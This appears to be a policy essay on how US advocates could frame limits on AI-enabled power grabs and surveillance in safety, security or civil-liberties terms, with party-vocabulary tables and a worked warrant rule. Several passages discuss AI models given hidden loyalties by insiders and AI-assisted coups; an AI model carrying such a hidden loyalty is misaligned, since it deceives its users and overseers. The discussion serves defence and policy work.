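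This is sensible advice, though hard to follow consistently. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which "a small group of oligarchs" makes the decisions that matter, and "oligarchs" is a word now associated with Democrats. Gentler terms are also less clear, since a legislator who hears "system integrity" may think of a software update. Anyone who looks up the research will still find "coups" in its title.

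Even the "rule of law" is politically neutral only while the parties agree on what the law is. Forethought's most basic rule for AI systems is that they should obey the law. On AXRP, Davidson asked what an automated military would do if California tried to secede, illegally but with wide support. He said that whoever automates the military will build in some answer, whether or not they mean to. One possibility he raised was to have the AI predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges acted in good faith, but Democrats and Republicans already disagree about whether they do.

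### What each party calls abuse of power

Republicans have a well-developed vocabulary for criticizing the abuse of state power. In 2023 the House created a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, chaired by Jim Jordan, and on his first day back in office Trump signed executive orders against "weaponization" and "federal censorship". Real grievances underlie this vocabulary, including the FBI's error-filled applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. When Republicans talk about the abuse of AI in particular, they most often point to the Chinese Communist Party.

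Democrats talk more about surveillance, presidents who exceed their powers, and the very rich. In his January 2025 farewell address, Biden warned that an "oligarchy" was taking shape in America, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont then toured the country under the slogan "Fighting Oligarchy". Older press coverage of AI shows the difference too. Research cited by Jacobson and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets tended to emphasize the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning ones promoted AI's security benefits and warned about foreign authoritarians.

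The meaning of "authoritarian" now also depends on the speaker. Vance used it in Paris for foreign regimes, mainly China. In its petition *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress applied it to the "increasingly unhinged, authoritarian Trump White House". People in Washington who say they work on "AI-enabled authoritarianism" will probably have to explain which of these they mean.

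The parties' fears nevertheless lead to some of the same rules. The table pairs them, with the point at which agreement would probably end.

| Abuse | Republican wording | Democratic wording | A rule both could accept | Where they would probably part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use AI against political opponents | Weaponized government | Executive overreach | Keep records of how agencies use AI, open to both parties in Congress | Which party is the current offender |
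| Agencies use AI to watch the public | Spying on Americans | Mass surveillance | Require a warrant | Immigration enforcement |
| A company or official slants what models tell people | Censorship | Oligarchs' control of information | Publish the instructions that models follow | Whether to limit false or hateful material |
| A company builds models with a hidden loyalty | Big Tech, or Chinese backdoors | Oligarchy | Independent audits of models in government use | How far to regulate private companies |
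| A foreign government uses AI for repression | Chinese Communist Party | Authoritarian regimes | Stop exports that help it | Whether American agencies should accept the same limits at home |

The third row is the most fragile. A Democrat who fears that a billionaire could tilt a popular chatbot may want the government to forbid it. A Republican would call that censorship, because the government would be deciding what chatbots may tell people. Publishing a model's instructions partly addresses both concerns because it lets outsiders see any tilt without letting officials choose the answers. Trump's "woke AI" order already accepts disclosure as one way to comply with its neutrality principle, and Forethought wants companies to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave.

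A Republican and a Forethought researcher could agree entirely about the Chinese government and still want opposite AI policies. Fear of losing to Beijing is a reason to move fast and to concentrate the best American AI in one secure government project. Forethought warns that such a project would sharply increase the risk of a coup in the United States, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its models.

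Party language is also a poor guide to what voters think. Jacobson and colleagues cite a survey in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, although they trusted the police less.

### Keeping the word "safety"

Advocates who want to limit these abuses could keep calling their work AI safety. Voters of both parties favor safety testing, nobody has measured any harm from the word, and by December 2026 the White House was using it too. The name also accurately describes auditing models for hidden loyalties.

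The term "safety" fits surveillance badly. Most engineers would call a system that tracks every citizen safe if it is reliable and secure and follows its operators' instructions, but those same qualities make it dangerous. An official who hears that mass surveillance is a safety problem may think that testing the software would solve it.

A defender of the word can reply that any name will come under attack once the work threatens somebody's interests. *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, makes this argument from climate change. Climate activists could appeal to polar bears and the future of everyone's children, but the industries that stood to lose spent heavily to make climate a left-wing cause. Activists then helped them by taking up unrelated causes. The essay calls bipartisan support "an unstable equilibrium" that takes constant effort to keep.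 It mainly advises AI safety advocates to argue publicly for the policies they need, such as rules on computing power, and to keep quiet about unrelated issues such as housing or the Middle East.

That discipline would help whatever the work is called. It is harder to apply to work on power, where nearly every example comes from the news. An advocate who never comments on the sitting president will look neutral, but she may have to ignore the best evidence for her case.

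### Calling it security or civil liberties

The argument for changing vocabulary is that testing for weapons risks survived at the Commerce Department under the heading of security, while work on fairness did not. Some groups already use the language of security. The Alliance for Secure AI put "secure" in its name, although its communications chief, Peyton Hornberger, told Woolf that existential threats were one of the movement's two main concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argues for a warrant requirement in terms an intelligence official might use, and includes a section on "preserving investigative uses".

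But agencies also use the word "security" when they ask for more surveillance. An advocate who adopts it accepts that the main question is what keeps the country secure, and agencies have more information and authority on that question than she does. The word also doesn't hide her political ties. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation also built the super PAC network that backed Bores, so a hostile researcher could connect the group to the network in minutes.

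"Civil liberties" describes the surveillance problem much better, and the phrase has defenders in both parties. The American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute both filed briefs for Anthropic. But civil liberties are mostly rights against the state, so a chief executive who plants a secret loyalty in his company's models may not violate anyone's rights until it is too late to stop him.

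It makes sense to use each term for the problem it fits. A secret loyalty is a security problem in the ordinary sense, because an insider tampers with a system. Davidson points out that security teams have mostly tried to stop people from copying a model's weights, while this threat requires them to prevent tampering with the weights. He also thinks a military buying AI will want proof that nobody has tampered with it, so companies could sell such proof as part of a good product. A defense contractor could support that without having a view on the risk of coups.

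### Leaving the AI safety organizations

A more drastic option is to separate the work from AI safety's funders and institutions, which would remove the easiest line of attack. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, advises against letting any one group become the symbolic "owner" of AI safety, and the same reasoning applies here. For example, an older civil liberties organization could campaign against AI surveillance with members and donors who have never thought about AI takeover.

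The two fields also disagree on substance, so some of the distance between them would be sincere. Many people worried about dangerous AI have wanted fewer developers and tighter control over who may use the best models. People worried about concentrated power usually want the reverse. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the AI safety community had put too much weight on restricting access, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, conceded that libertarian defenders of open-source AI might have had a healthy instinct about centralization. 80,000 Hours also notes that stricter government oversight of companies, which most AI safety groups favor, could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

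Separation would weaken the work, however, because the people who know how to find a hidden loyalty in a model are mostly AI safety researchers, and a few dozen specialists are too few to divide between two camps. Trying to conceal old ties would also do more damage than the ties themselves, because a reporter could find them.

Some would object that the fields belong together. One reader of the "second cause" essay replied that AI will most likely kill everyone by first producing a dictatorship, and accused the safety movement of building tools that keep AI loyal to "the powerful few". If he is right, concentrated power is part of the safety movement's original cause. A partial separation would answer both sides. Researchers could keep openly sharing methods and funders, while groups with their own money and their own reasons ran the political campaigns.

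### Taking partisan allies

Some advocates think seeking support from both parties is a mistake, because one party's strong commitment to a law is more useful than mild interest from both. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and is still in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and because they don't hold the White House, they have an immediate reason to limit the president.

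Most of those who acted on the Anthropic dispute were Democrats. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Democrats saw the annual defense bill as the right place for limits on military AI. Republican senator Thom Tillis called the administration's treatment of the company "sophomoric", but he was leaving the Senate.

The main drawback is that a party's enthusiasm for limiting presidents may last only until it elects one. A law passed now would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Allies also want things in return. Leicht complains in *The Flood* that AI safety advocates joined with child safety groups, unions and populists in a coalition that is very good at blocking bills but unable to make a deal. Most of its members would never accept federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange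 for narrow safety rules, so the advocates could not offer that trade even if they wanted to.

Leicht describes a bargain over state laws, but a coalition against surveillance would face a similar problem. Its Democratic members might insist on protecting immigrants, and its Republican members might then leave. The best response is to let each ally work separately for the same rule. In July 2026 Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to make federal agencies get a warrant before obtaining data from local surveillance cameras, according to an article in the right-wing magazine *The New American* (Tennant, 2026, *Congressmen Want to Force Feds to Get Warrant to Access Local Surveillance-camera*). His bill can restrain AI even if he never joins a coalition with Democrats or uses the term "AI safety".

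### One rule in three vocabularies

An invented example shows how much the words could accomplish. Suppose a senator drafts this rule:

*A federal agency may not use AI to search or combine records in order to identify, profile or track American citizens unless a judge has issued a warrant for each of them. If a life is in danger, the agency may act first and must apply for the warrant within 48 hours.*

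The rule would close two existing gaps. The first arose under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They also collected Americans' messages to those foreigners, which officials could then search. The second is that agencies can buy Americans' data from brokers, which had worried Anthropic. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans in such programs. A limit on what an analyst may look up protects less when software can read everything and summarize it for her.

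The senator could introduce the same two sentences in three ways. The lists of supporters and opponents are guesses based on the positions these people and groups have taken on similar proposals.

| Vocabulary | How the bill might open | Probable supporters | Probable opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | "To protect the public from unsafe uses of AI by federal agencies" | AI safety groups; Democrats who want limits on military AI | The White House; Republicans who associate the phrase with Biden; intelligence hawks in both parties |
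| Security | "To secure Americans' private data against misuse by insiders and foreign spies" | Americans for Responsible Innovation; some China hawks; Democrats with national security backgrounds | The White House; intelligence agencies, which would call the rule itself a threat to security; data brokers |
| Civil liberties | "To stop the government from searching Americans by machine without a warrant" | Republicans such as Self; Demand Progress; libertarian and civil rights groups | The White House; the FBI; intelligence hawks in both parties |

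In practice, drafters mix these vocabularies. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who once worked for the CIA, introduced a bill in March 2026 to bar the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans, launch nuclear weapons, or kill without human authorization. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) calls for AI that is "safe, secure, and assured", but she more often talks about "left and right limits", a military term for the edges of the area a soldier may fire into. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat with a similar bill, told Defense One (2026) that she wanted to keep AI in warfare "smart and safe".

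The civil liberties version would probably attract the widest support, because a similar proposal nearly passed the House with votes from both parties. In April 2024 the House considered requiring officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages under Section 702. The Biden administration lobbied against the proposal, which failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Republicans supported it by 128 to 86, and Democrats opposed it by 126 to 84.

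Trump had told Republicans that month to "KILL FISA", saying the government had used the law to spy on his campaign. In March 2026, as president, he called for a "clean" extension of the program, without new limits. The law and the arguments had hardly changed in two years, but he now ran the agencies that use it. Describing the issue in different words would not have kept him opposed to the law.

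Some Democrats also sided with the agencies. In April 2026, 42 of them helped House Republicans pass an extension that Representative Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat, said had "no meaningful reforms" (Corbett, 2026, *42 House Democrats Join GOP in Passing Warrantless Mass Surveillance Bill*). The program expired in June anyway. In November its supporters wanted to revive it through the defense bill before the new Democratic majority could change it, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who had opposed the warrant requirement under both Biden and Trump, helped them.

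The agencies' objection is serious. To get a warrant, an investigator must usually show a judge good reason to suspect someone, but she may be searching because she does not yet know whom to suspect. An honest government would resist this rule because it would lose some leads, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that government from a dishonest one that resisted because it would lose a way to watch its opponents.

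BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that when Anthropic objected to mass surveillance, the Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited using AI for it. If so, a law against it would require little change from the department. But a defense secretary can rewrite guidelines, and the department had refused to leave the same promise in Anthropic's contract.

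Changing a rule's substance can win votes that rewording it cannot, though each change gives something up. In June, Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that the first draft of the Senate defense bill included limits on military AI, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties. But her bill covers only the Defense Department, so it would bind the National Security Agency but not the FBI or Homeland Security, which do much more of their work inside the country.

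The word "citizens" in the invented rule is a similar compromise. It might keep the support of Republicans who want to use AI to find people for deportation, but lose the support of Democrats who want to protect everyone in the country. It would also be awkward to apply, because an agency often cannot tell who is a citizen until it has searched.

The senator could also have the rule take effect the day after the January 2029 presidential inauguration. Members of Congress would then vote without knowing which party's president it would bind, which is as close as a statute can come to the ignorance Forethought's argument relies on. Trump would have less reason to veto the rule, because it would never limit him. But it would also leave his administration free to use AI this way for two more years.
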